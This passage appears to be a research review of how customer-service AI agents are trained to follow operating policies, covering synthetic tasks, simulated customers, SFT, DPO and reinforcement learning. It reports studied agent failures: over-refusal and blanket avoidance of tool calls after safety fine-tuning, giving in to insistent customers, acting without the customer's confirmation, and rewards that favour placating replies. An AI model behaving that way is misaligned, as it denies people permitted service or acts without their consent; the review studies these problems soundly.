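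CoVe has its own gap, because each constraint is something the agent must achieve. That suits Ana's request, but the correct outcome for Ben is that nothing changes, and the method as described has no obvious way to specify that. The airline scores in the table are another reason for caution, because they are all below 48%, the share of airline tasks in which an agent that never made a write call would leave the database in the correct state.

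Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*, take another approach. Their system, AReaL-SEA, combines reinforcement learning with a data-generating agent that improves its own process, and it writes an executable checker for each dialogue. A checker for Ben's case could test that his reservation is still active and that no refund has gone out. The same checker can filter examples and supply the reward. Gao and colleagues find that errors by the simulated user make the reward noisy even when the checker is correct.

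### Building tasks from rules and from the agent's mistakes

The SENTINEL pipeline creates tasks for a simulated bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. A language model, Kimi-K3, searches the documents for the rules that settle a situation and quotes each one. A program checks that every quotation appears word for word in the documents. Kimi-K3 then invents a customer whose records make those rules apply, writes the correct tool calls and runs them. A separate reviewer model checks that the outcome is unique and that the rules allow it.

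Each task also contains a lure that invites a particular mistake. The customer may insist, or may reveal the deciding detail only when asked, or the records may hold a value just past a threshold. In the invented airline, a booking made 25 hours ago would be a better lure than Ben's, made nine days ago, because an agent that checks carelessly would accept it.

During reinforcement learning, the pipeline also adapts its tasks to the agent. GRPO learns from differences between rollouts of the same task, so it learns little from tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. Wang and colleagues run each task eight times. If all eight rollouts succeed, Kimi-K3 writes a harder version with a stronger lure. If none succeed, Kimi-K3 finds the step where the agent goes wrong and writes an easier task around that step alone. If results are mixed, Kimi-K3 sorts the failures by type and writes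 new tasks for each type. In one type, a customer adds up their cash back wrongly and complains, and the agent gives in and files a dispute that the records don't support.

The bank's SFT data had only 792 trajectories. The retail and airline models started from an existing dataset instead. The table shows success on held-out tasks at each stage.

| Domain and model | Before training | After SFT | GRPO, fixed tasks | GRPO, new tasks added |
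|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Qwen3.5-27B | 25.0% | 48.3% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Banking, Qwen3.5-9B | 9.2% | 39.2% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| Retail, Qwen3-4B | 73.3% | 75.8% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Airline, Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 81.2% |

Most of the improvement in banking comes from SFT. The last column is consistently higher than the one before it, but the test sets are small. A five-point difference is six runs out of 120 in banking and four out of 80 in airline. Each method's reported score also comes from the checkpoint that scored highest on the test set, which inflates the results for both.

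Their comparisons within banking give more evidence about why new tasks help. When Kimi-K3 wrote tasks without seeing how the agent had failed, success was 55.8%, the same as with no new tasks. A model trained on 486 tasks written in advance reached 58.3%, and one trained on 100 of them reached 57.5%. The full method reached 60.8% with 78 targeted tasks added to the original ones. This suggests that for reinforcement learning, a few tasks aimed at current mistakes help more than several hundred general ones, although the differences again amount to a handful of runs.

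### Which steps to copy from a successful conversation

A trajectory can end well and still contain a step the agent had no good reason to take. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp, then confirms only the lamp. If the agent exchanged both, the shop's software would accept the call, and a filter that checks only for tool errors would keep it as a good example.

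Their method decides separately for each step t whether the model should learn to reproduce it:

$$m_t = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[q \preceq A] \cdot e_t \cdot v_t$$

Every factor is 0 or 1, and the model is trained to imitate a step only if their product is 1. R is 1 if the whole conversation succeeded. The second factor is 1 if the task's required operations, q, appear in the right order among the relevant actions taken, A. For a tool call, e_t is 1 if the call ran without an error. The last factor, v_t, is 1 if the agent could see that the tool existed and had already seen any identifiers it used, such as an order number. Other steps stay in the conversation as context. For example, if a customer lookup by email fails and the agent then asks for a name and postcode, the model learns to recover without learning to make the failed call.

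This test is stricter than an end-state filter, but it can still miss rule violations. If Ana types her reservation number into the chat, a call to cancel that reservation uses only visible information, even if the agent never checked when she booked. The call would fail the test only if the task listed that lookup as a required operation.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on 11,583 to 19,937 trajectories each, without reinforcement learning. On τ²-bench's test tasks, each run once, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25.0% to 74.2% after training on 14,819 trajectories. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 28.3% to 84.2%.

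The step-by-step filter seems to account for little of this. Compared with a looser filter based on success, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench score from 71.7% to 74.2%, a difference too small to confirm from single runs. The weighting of training examples mattered much more. Each conversation yields several examples, so long conversations dominate if every example counts equally. Giving each conversation the same total weight raised the score from 52.5% to 74.2% on identical data.

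More examples didn't always help either. In a separate test, the researchers enlarged the training set from 13,986 to 15,805 trajectories by adding repeats of interaction patterns it already covered, and τ²-bench success fell from 82.5% to 75.0%.

Scores from different papers aren't comparable. The papers test different variants of Qwen3-4B, with different simulated users and different subsets of the τ²-bench airline tasks, and the models' scores before training range from 15% to 56%.

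### Requests to refuse beside requests to grant

A pipeline that begins with write calls tends to produce customers whose requests the rules allow. Suppose the generator in APIGen-MT proposes cancelling Ben's ticket. The proposal fails the unit test on booking dates, and the generator gets feedback to correct it. The simplest fix is to change the booking date, which makes Ben eligible to cancel, as Ana is. A model trained only on such data gets many examples of completed cancellations and few of refusals.

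Adding refusals creates the opposite risk, that the model learns to refuse whenever a conversation resembles one of the refusal examples. If every customer who should be refused is pushy, the agent can score well in training by refusing pushy customers. Designers can guard against this by pairing tasks. For example, they can take Ana's task and change only the booking date, moving it back by a day, so that the correct outcome changes but the only evidence for it is in the reservation record. A second pair would have a customer who argues throughout, with insurance in one task and without it in the other. To pass all four tasks, an agent has to check the facts that the rule depends on.

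When the SENTINEL pipeline generates tasks in advance, it writes a separate task for each case that the bank's rules treat differently, such as each account tier. Of the 932 tasks it accepted, 580 require a refusal. In 559 of these, the customer first asks for something forbidden, pushes back once or twice and then makes another request that the agent has to carry out, so an agent that refuses everything fails. The other 21 require only a refusal.

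The right proportion of refusals is less clear. In the existing data that Wang and colleagues used for their retail and airline models, requests that the agent can't fulfil make up 53% of the airline trajectories and 19% of the retail ones. On τ²-bench, 48% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks call for a refusal. A company's customers might rarely ask for anything forbidden, and an agent trained on data that is half refusals could be too cautious for them. None of the experiments above compares matched with unmatched tasks, so the case for matching rests on reasoning alone. The main results are overall success rates, which don't show how much of each gain came from better refusals.

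Examples that involve one rule at a time won't teach an agent how rules interact. If Ana asks for her refund as a gift card, the first rule of the invented airline allows the cancellation but the third forbids the gift card, so the agent has to cancel and refuse the gift card. Prabhakar and colleagues create longer tasks by joining simple ones that have already passed unit tests. They then rerun the tests on the combined actions, because two actions that are each permitted can conflict, such as returning and cancelling the same order.

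The order of actions can also matter. In one retail task that Hu and colleagues describe, a customer wants a new delivery address and different items. Changing the items alters the order's status, and the shop then no longer accepts a new address. An agent trained with another method changed the items first and failed the task.

### Data generated inside the test's own domains

Most of these pipelines generate training data for the same simulated businesses that appear in the test. The training and test data can share tasks, customer records, or rules and tools, and a high score means something different in each case.

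Overlap between training and test tasks is the most serious problem. Hu and colleagues built training conversations from the same 50 τ-bench airline tasks on which they then tested, and they label that result as having this overlap. For τ²-bench, they kept to the official split between training and test tasks. But τ²-bench's airline and retail domains are refined versions of τ-bench's, so some of its test tasks may still resemble ones used in training. In telecom, different training and test tasks can combine some of the same faults, which may have contributed to the 30-billion-parameter model's rise from 12.5% to 95.0% in that domain.

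Overlap in records is easier to remove. Chen and colleagues generated a new database in the style of τ²-bench's, and Wang and colleagues wrote new customers for every task. In both cases, the model is still trained and tested on the same rules and tools. This is what a company wants when it trains an agent on its own operating policy, but a higher score shows that the model handles one rule document better and is little evidence that it would do better with documents it hasn't seen.

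Selecting training data with the test's own grader can also reproduce the grader's faults. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) keeps only trajectories that earn the full benchmark reward, so its training data can include violations that the reward ignores, and learning them wouldn't lower the test score.

Even a modest change of test can expose how narrow a gain is. Salesforce's 3-billion-parameter model averaged 38.2% on τ-bench in 2025, but only 19.6% when Chen and colleagues ran it on τ²-bench's versions of the same two domains. The 70-billion-parameter model fell much less, from 56.2% to 51.5%. (The two evaluations differed in other ways too, including whether the agent had a tool for writing down its thoughts.)

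### Invented tools, more data and the choice of training method

Developers can avoid the test's domains by making conversations from ordinary text or by inventing businesses. Lyu and colleagues also invented the tools. A language model reads a description of a person and writes a task that person might need done, roughly four tools for doing it, and something the agent must not do. One task is to produce a newsletter for an elderly person. The agent may not use the transcription tool on recordings longer than 90 seconds. It also breaks the rule if it transcribes a recording without first confirming the length, and an end-state check misses this kind of procedural violation.

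Another language model makes up these tools' responses, since no real software runs them. It keeps a list of earlier calls so that the same call gets the same answer in every rollout. There is also no database to compare, so a model grades each rollout against a list of steps to complete and questions to ask the customer. If the agent does anything forbidden, the reward is zero, no matter how much of the job it finished.

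The pipeline that produced the 15,096 tasks also rewrites detailed requests as vague ones and gives the missing details to the simulated user, so the agent has to ask for them. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on these tasks and about 4,000 maths and search problems, then tested it on τ²-bench, whose tools were not included in this training.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
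|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8% | 32.5% |
| Maths and search problems only | 22.0% | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| Tool tasks with nothing hidden | 22.0% | 28.9% | 35.3% |
| Full method | 34.5% | 38.2% | 57.2% |

When the request already contained every detail, the tool tasks added almost nothing to the gains from maths and search problems. The benefit apparently comes from practice at finding out what the request leaves out, which an agent also needs to do before it can tell Ana from Ben. The experiment doesn't show whether the forbidden actions helped, because every reported version of the tool tasks included them.

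Lyu and colleagues also found that training on 15,000 tool-use samples instead of 5,000 clearly improved results on τ²-bench. With equal amounts of data, reinforcement learning produced much larger gains than SFT on trajectories from Qwen3-235B. They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the wider variety of trajectories a model produces when it explores for itself.

Chen and colleagues found the reverse. SFT brought Qwen3-4B to 51.2%, reinforcement learning alone to 40.7%, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning to 46.9%. They attribute the weaker results with reinforcement learning to the simulated user. To save money, they used only Qwen3-235B as the simulator during reinforcement learning, and weaker simulators often mistook a clarifying question from the agent for a sign that the task was finished and ended the conversation. When they generated SFT data, 74.0% of conversations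 succeeded with Gemini 3 Pro as the simulated user, compared with 38.7% with Qwen3-235B.

How closely the training examples resemble the test may also matter. CoVe's examples come from the same kind of shop and airline as the test, so a model can copy procedures it will need there. The examples in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* involve unrelated tools, so copying them is less likely to help with an airline's cancellation rules.

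In the SENTINEL experiments, reinforcement learning after SFT raised success in all four settings, with the stronger Kimi-K3 as the customer. SFT may also need less data when reinforcement learning follows it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) uses 20,000 verified trajectories for models trained by SFT alone, but only about 3,000 to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

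## How does the simulated user shape what the agent learns?

During reinforcement learning, an agent learns from its conversations with a simulated customer. If that customer always states the facts clearly and accepts the first refusal, the agent gets no practice with customers who are unclear or keep pushing, and rules are often hardest to follow with them.

### Why rules are harder to keep over many turns

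Customers reveal facts late and change their minds, so an agent has to keep rechecking which rules apply. If a customer agrees to cancel one ticket and then decides to cancel a different one, the earlier confirmation doesn't cover the new write call. By the time a rule matters, many messages and tool results may also separate it from the current turn.

Repeated pressure gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each time Ben repeats his request, the agent has a 5% chance of giving in. If the attempts are independent, its chance of giving in at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

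*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) measures how success changes over a conversation, although its tasks test general tool use and not operating policies. Each of its 2,620 problems starts with a vague request, such as asking when a "big game" is on. The simulated user withholds a few details (here the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October) until the agent asks for them, then makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation. A language model judges the agent's success on each of the three requests separately.

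Claude Opus 4.8 did best of nine models, resolving 69.6% of individual requests but all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. Most of that gap comes from requiring three successes instead of one, since three independent requests with a 69.6% success rate would all succeed 34% of the time. All nine models also scored lower on both follow-ups than on the first request, which is better evidence that later turns are harder. Opus 4.8 went from 74.7% to 65.4% and then 68.6%. This drop may be partly an artefact, because the judge sees only the tool results for the current request and can penalise an agent for reusing something it looked up earlier. Gholami and colleagues haven't established how much this affects the scores.

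### How a simulated user is built, and how its errors reach the reward

The prompt for a simulated user usually contains a goal, the facts the customer knows, instructions on how to behave, and a rule for ending the conversation. In Ben's prompt, the goal would be to get his ticket cancelled, and the facts would be his reservation number and booking date. The simulated user would offer to take a gift card if the agent hesitated, and would stop once the agent had cancelled the ticket or refused twice.

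The simulated user's behaviour has a large effect on the conversation. Cho, Jeong and Park (2026), in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, first generated conversations aimed only at solving a task, which averaged 12.8 turns. They then added a simulated user that asks for one or two parts of the task at a time, comments on each answer, and ends the conversation only when it has everything it wanted. The average rose to 21.8 turns. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) keeps each task fixed and adds a paragraph to the simulated customer's prompt that makes the customer, for example, terse, sceptical, frustrated or vague. A program writes these paragraphs, and a language model repeatedly revises the program to make the resulting conversations more like those of real people.

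Without such instructions, simulated customers tend to be too helpful, because the models that play them are assistants trained to be clear and cooperative. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls this tendency "benevolence bias".

An overly helpful customer can earn the agent a reward it doesn't deserve. Suppose the simulated Ana begins by saying she has thought it over and confirms the cancellation. An agent that never asks for confirmation still receives the full reward, and after many such conversations it may learn to cancel without asking.

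*UserProxyBench* (2026) measured a similar effect by running one fixed agent with seven simulators. Among successful runs, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed too much, but earned the same reward. Training would therefore reinforce conversations in which the agent had checked less. The study didn't train an agent on these conversations, so the size of the lasting effect is unknown.

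Simulator errors can also make a good rollout fail. A weak simulator may mistake a clarifying question for the end of the task and end the conversation, as happened in the CoVe experiments. The agent then gets no reward, even though its question was sensible. GRPO compares that rollout with higher-scoring ones and makes the agent less likely to ask the question again.

Checking and rewriting the simulated customer's messages improves them somewhat. Gholami and colleagues had a language model check each message for faults such as repetition or invented facts, and rewrite it if necessary. The model flagged 42.7% of the 1,272 messages tested. Rewriting reduced the number of defects detected by a separate set of fixed rules from 335 to 197. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs of original and rewritten messages, people preferred the rewritten one in 76.

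### Putting the simulated user inside reinforcement learning

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as the first for tool-using agents to include a simulated user in the reinforcement learning loop. The researchers began with SFT on about 2,000 synthetic trajectories from nine settings, then ran GRPO on the 165 original τ-bench tasks, with GPT-4o as the customer, eight rollouts per task and at most 30 turns per rollout. The reward depended only on completing the task. They dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts because it hindered learning.

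The table shows the success of their largest model, Qwen3-32B, on τ²-bench, where GPT-4.1 played the customer.

| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| SFT only | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% |

The retail and airline gains are large, but the training tasks came from the same two domains. In telecom, which was new to the model, SFT lowered the score, and reinforcement learning then raised it to slightly above its original level. Zhao and colleagues compared stages of training but didn't vary the kind of simulated customer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from a customer who responds to the agent.

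As training went on, the agents also handed fewer customers over to a human. The researchers interpret this as greater efficiency. But a handover is sometimes the right response, so the drop could mean that the agents stopped giving up too early or that they stopped escalating cases that needed a human.

A later method, from *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), makes the simulated customer's reactions part of the training signal. The customer attaches a private label to each message. The agent's preceding turn earns +1 if the customer confirms something or supplies requested information, and −1 if the customer challenges a proposal, asks for clarification or changes the goal. The end-state reward still carries more weight. Adding the labels to otherwise identical training raised average success over nine τ-bench-style domains from 34.7%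 to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain came in telecom. On τ²-bench retail, the larger model's score fell from 69.0% to 62.3%.

These labels could work against rule-following. If the agent correctly refuses Ben, he will probably challenge the refusal, and the agent's turn will earn −1. An agent that agrees to cancel will earn +1 for that turn when he confirms. The end-state reward should outweigh this if the agent then cancels the ticket. But if no rollout cancels the ticket, their rewards differ only because of the labels, and a plain refusal could score below a vague answer that keeps Ben happy for another turn. The main results are success rates, which don't show whether this happens.

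### Customers who leave things out

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent trained with ideal customers handles one who is harder to follow. They left the simulated customer unchanged but removed some of its sentences before they reached the agent. Each sentence after the opening message had a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with a marker for inaudible speech. The customer doesn't know that anything is missing. This reduces how much the agent hears without changing what the customer wants or knows, whereas a prompt to "be vague" might change that too.

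They trained Qwen3.5 models with GRPO on 80 retail tasks from τ²-bench and tested them on 34 others. They did the same with ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings, with 120 tasks for training and 70 for testing. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate with a clear customer and with one whose messages lose 40% of their sentences.

| Customer in training | Retail, clear | Retail, 40% lost | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, 40% lost |
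|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Clear | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% lost | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% lost | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

The agent trained with clear customers scored 12.7 points lower on retail and 10.9 points lower on ToolWOZ when sentences were missing. Training with unclear customers instead made no difference beyond the variation between runs. Mixing clear and unclear customers, or making them gradually less clear, didn't reliably help either.

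A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete did not clearly change the agent's success either, though it made the agent about five times as likely to ask after a lost sentence. Bao and colleagues also copied 150 conversations at points where something important seemed to be missing and continued each in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every lost sentence recovered only 12%. An audit later found labelling errors in 45 of the 150 conversations. In the other 105, a single question recovered 25% of the gain.

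Their most important result for rule-following is in an appendix. When the lost sentence was the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained retail agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. Training with clear customers raised the agent's success rate, but the trained agent went ahead without hearing the "yes" 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final database, and cooperative customers presumably agreed to nearly every proposal, so waiting for an answer didn't increase the reward.

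As a remedy, Bao and colleagues propose STAGPO, which assigns credit to individual turns, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same credit. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is still missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns from different rollouts when their notes describe the same situation, so a turn that asks for a missing date can earn more credit than one that books without it.

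On ToolWOZ, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with STAGPO and unclear customers reached 81.5% when 40% of sentences were lost, recovering 6.9 of the 10.9 points that the agent trained by GRPO with clear customers had lost. But STAGPO with clear customers reached 80.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training method rather than the unclear customers. The 2-billion-parameter model reached 76.8% with unclear customers and 72.9% with clear ones, so unclear customers may have helped a little there. On retail, the larger model reached 42.7% on a smaller set of test tasks, which isn't clearly better than the 41.2% from ordinary training.

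### Changing the customer's mood, or the model that plays the customer

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) varies how customers feel while keeping what they want the same. Its 580 tasks cover ten kinds of business. Each customer has one of 22 emotions, such as frustration, anxiety or relief, combined with levels of politeness, urgency and trust. A customer can leave dissatisfied, which counts as a failure if the task isn't finished.

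Besides the customer's mood, the model that plays the customer has a large effect on an agent's overall score on this benchmark. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, GLM-5.3 was the best agent, with an average success rate of 78.6% and a pass^3 of 66.5%. With Qwen3-235B as the customer, GLM-5.3's pass^3 on the same tasks was less than half as high, at 31.7%, and the best agent was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 32.2%.

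Singh and colleagues also use walkouts to select training data. Their pipeline discards conversations in which the agent annoyed the customer with needless questions, even if it might have eventually solved the task. After SFT on 1,958 of the remaining trajectories, Qwen3-8B's pass^3 rose from 8.4% to 19.8% with Qwen3-235B simulating the customer. But when the agent must follow a rule such as "ask before changing anything", an impatient customer may find the required confirmation as irritating as a pointless question, and the filter would then remove examples of the agent following the rule.

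### Learning the simulator from real people

Comparisons with real customers can show which simulators are realistic. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real people. When three leading commercial models played the customer, it scored between 82.4% and 84.4%. With two small Qwen3.5 models that had no special training for the role, it scored about 15 points lower than with people. With simulators built for the role, its score was always within 10.3 points of its score with people. Many published τ-bench scores rely on general-purpose models as customers, so they may well overstate how well an agent would do with real customers.

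MIMESIS is such a simulator, and one version has 9 billion parameters. Phan and colleagues first trained it to predict the human side of real conversations with assistants. They then trained it on conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, which taught it to write a private reason before each message. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward 13 kinds of behaviour found in those records, including changing the goal step by step and not answering clarifying questions. They trained these behaviours in customer-support scenarios with written service policies. Any impossible request from the simulated customer had to conflict with a stated policy, and the customer could withhold only information it knew.

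The researchers then froze the simulator and trained agents against it with GRPO. They tested the agents in eight interactive environments with nine simulators that hadn't appeared in training. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.10, while agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54 and scored higher with all nine simulators. Adding coaching notes based on the simulator's private reasons raised the average to 31.09. This is good evidence that training with a more realistic user builds skills that carry over to other simulated users. However, the scores measure task performance, not whether the agents followed rules any better.

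*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tested its agents with real people. Fine-tuning the agents on conversations with varied simulated customers raised task success by 23% over the default baselines.

### Firmer agents or suspicious ones?

A firm agent refuses Ben however often he asks but still serves Ana when she is rude or unclear, while a merely suspicious agent refuses both. Firmness matters because tests with cooperative simulated customers overstate how safe rule-bound agents are with customers who deliberately try to get around the rules, as Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*.

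So far, the evidence suggests that training with harder or more varied customers makes agents more capable, though this depends on the kind of difficulty. Varied, lifelike customers helped in two studies, while removing sentences mostly didn't. Agents also improved with live people, which is evidence against the idea that such training simply makes them suspicious, since an agent that turned away ordinary customers would probably have done worse. But none of these results shows that the agents became firmer, because an overall success rate counts correct refusals and completed requests together.

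Some evidence suggests that caution can make agents less effective. In the retail experiments by Bao and colleagues, agents trained with unclear customers scored 7 to 9 points lower with clear customers than the agent trained with clear ones. Customers also had to say more, at 28.7 sentences per conversation with the agent trained at 40% loss compared with 19.1. These results don't necessarily mean that the agents refused more requests. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) is a closer parallel to excessive refusal. It trains a separate guard model on permitted and forbidden tool calls. In a pilot on a new set of tools, the guard reduced the share of forbidden calls that got through from 20.0% to 2.2%, but it also blocked about 13 percentage points more of the permitted ones. An agent trained mainly on customers it should refuse could similarly refuse more requests that it should allow.

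In the missing experiment, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same mix of permitted and forbidden requests, one with cooperative customers and one with insistent ones. They would then test both agents on all four combinations of request and customer, counting violations, over-refusals and skipped confirmations separately. The reward would have to cover confirmation as well as the final database state. Otherwise, training with insistent customers might only teach the agent a different way to reach the correct final state.

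## What do good examples teach, and what do violations add?

A developer can train an agent on conversations that went well, conversations in which it broke a rule, or both. SFT uses only the good ones, while DPO compares good ones with bad ones.

### Imitating successful trajectories

SFT treats a trajectory as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which fine-tunes a model on 30,395 tool-use trajectories, gives the usual loss, which training minimises:

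$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{i \in A(z)} \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})\right]$$

Here z is a trajectory, A(z) is the set of positions that the agent wrote, and π_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to each token given all earlier tokens. The customer's messages and the tool results stay in the sequence as context, but the sum doesn't include them. Otherwise, training would teach the agent to write the customer's lines and make up reservation records. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) also divides the loss by the number of tokens it covers, so that long trajectories don't dominate.

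The examples can come from a stronger model or from the model itself. In rejection sampling, a developer runs a model several times on each task, discards the attempts that fail a check, and fine-tunes on the rest. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to school maths problems, sampling 100 answers per problem, keeping the correct ones and removing those that repeated the same calculation. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters, but didn't improve for one with 33 billion, whose correct answers were less varied. An agent that always handles Ana's request the same way would probably also learn little from more copies of that conversation.

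Discarding every failed attempt wastes good steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a manual review of 20 failed agent trajectories, in which at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. In its method, a language model marks the steps worth copying. *WEFT* (2026) splits a long job into smaller tasks and checks each one as the teacher model finishes it. If a check fails, the software restores the conversation and the records to their state before that task, and the teacher retries only that task.

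### What imitation leaves out

Suppose the training data includes a conversation in which the agent looks up Ben's reservation and refuses to cancel it. SFT makes that refusal more likely and everything else the agent could have written less likely. But the loss doesn't distinguish a forbidden cancellation from a refusal in different words, because neither appears in the example. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, call this a "positive-only" signal. The example shows what the expert did, but not how the model's own likely mistake differs from it.

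Adding violations with warnings to the SFT data doesn't solve the problem. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on insecure code that came with explicit warnings not to use it. These models wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained on such code without warnings and 16.7% before training. An SFT example of Ben's forbidden cancellation could likewise teach the agent to cancel, even with a warning.

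Imitation can teach a prohibition that has no exceptions. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes in which a program had replaced five ingredients, such as butter and garlic. The prompts never mentioned a ban. When asked which ingredients it would choose for dishes that weren't in the training data, the model left out all five for 89.7% of the dishes, up from 4.0%. But its answers about what other cooks use became less accurate. When asked what a professional chef would put in the traditional dish, it included at least one of the five in 35.7% of cases, down from 93.0%. Agarwal then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for leaving the ingredients out of its own recipes and including them in a chef's. That model went back to including them almost everywhere.

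Most operating rules are conditional. Cancelling is right for Ana and wrong for Ben, so an agent that learns "don't cancel" has learned the wrong rule. In an experiment in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on safety examples for agents cut its score on a multi-turn tool-calling test from 64% to 17%. The model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls in general.

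### Learning from pairs

DPO supplies the missing comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train on triples: a context x, a preferred continuation y_w and a rejected one y_l. For Ben, x would contain the operating policy, his request, and the reservation record showing an uninsured booking from nine days ago. The preferred continuation y_w would be a message explaining that the airline can't cancel the ticket, and y_l would be a call to the cancellation tool. The loss is

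$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \quad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The ratio ρ measures how much more or less likely a continuation has become since then. The function σ turns the scaled logarithm into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. The update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

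At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of refusing Ben and halves the probability of cancelling, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β = 0.1. It would fall by the same amount if the refusal became half as likely and the cancellation eight times less likely, because the loss depends only on the first ratio divided by the second. In that second case, the lost probability goes to some third response, which may be worse than either.

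*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. In one experiment, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) reports a related problem from a comparison of 16 DPO configurations on τ²-bench. In the best configuration, the preferred actions became slightly more likely than under the reference model. In another, they became much less likely and the agent lost skills in the airline and retail domains, even though the gap between preferred and rejected actions was larger.

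Adding the SFT loss on the preferred examples to the DPO loss is a common way to keep the probability of those examples from falling. Chen and Yuille do this, and take the rejected actions from the model being trained. At each step of an expert trajectory, the model proposes four actions. The method discards any that match the expert's action and uses the most likely of the rest as the rejected example. On τ-bench's retail tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 41.4% of the time after this training, compared with 21.7% after SFT and 40.0% after GRPO. However, the method treats every departure from the expert as a mistake, including a harmless lookup in a different order, so the gain shows better task performance but not necessarily better rule-following.

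The pairs also need to include overcautious mistakes. For *ToolRLA* (2026), compliance officers compared answers to sensitive customer questions, such as requests for market forecasts. After DPO on their 2,038 pairs, the agent at first over-refused 8% of the time. Adding about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer beat an overcautious one, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.2, reduced this to 1.5%. In the invented airline, such a pair would start after Ana has confirmed. The cancellation call would be the preferred continuation, and another question or a refusal would be the rejected one. Without this pair, cancellation calls would appear only as rejected examples in the pairs described so far.

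### Labels from a compiled policy checker

A policy checker can label every step of thousands of trajectories, which officers can't do by hand. *NOMOS* shows how to produce a checker from a written policy. A program splits the document into clauses, and a language model turns each clause into a rule that names a condition and the tools it applies to. The model must choose the condition from a list that people have programmed in advance. For example, it turns the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the cabin is basic economy. The language model repeats the extraction five times, and the compiler keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the runs.

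Many of the extracted rules can't work as written. One rule was meant to make the shop's agent identify each customer first, but it also blocked the two lookup tools the agent needs to do that. For the airline, simple checks against the list of tools repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules. Merging duplicates and dropping rules without majority support left 10.

Other errors appear only when the rules are tested on real trajectories. One telecom clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned it into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. When replayed on successful runs, this rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Training on its labels would have taught the agent that the correct action was a violation.

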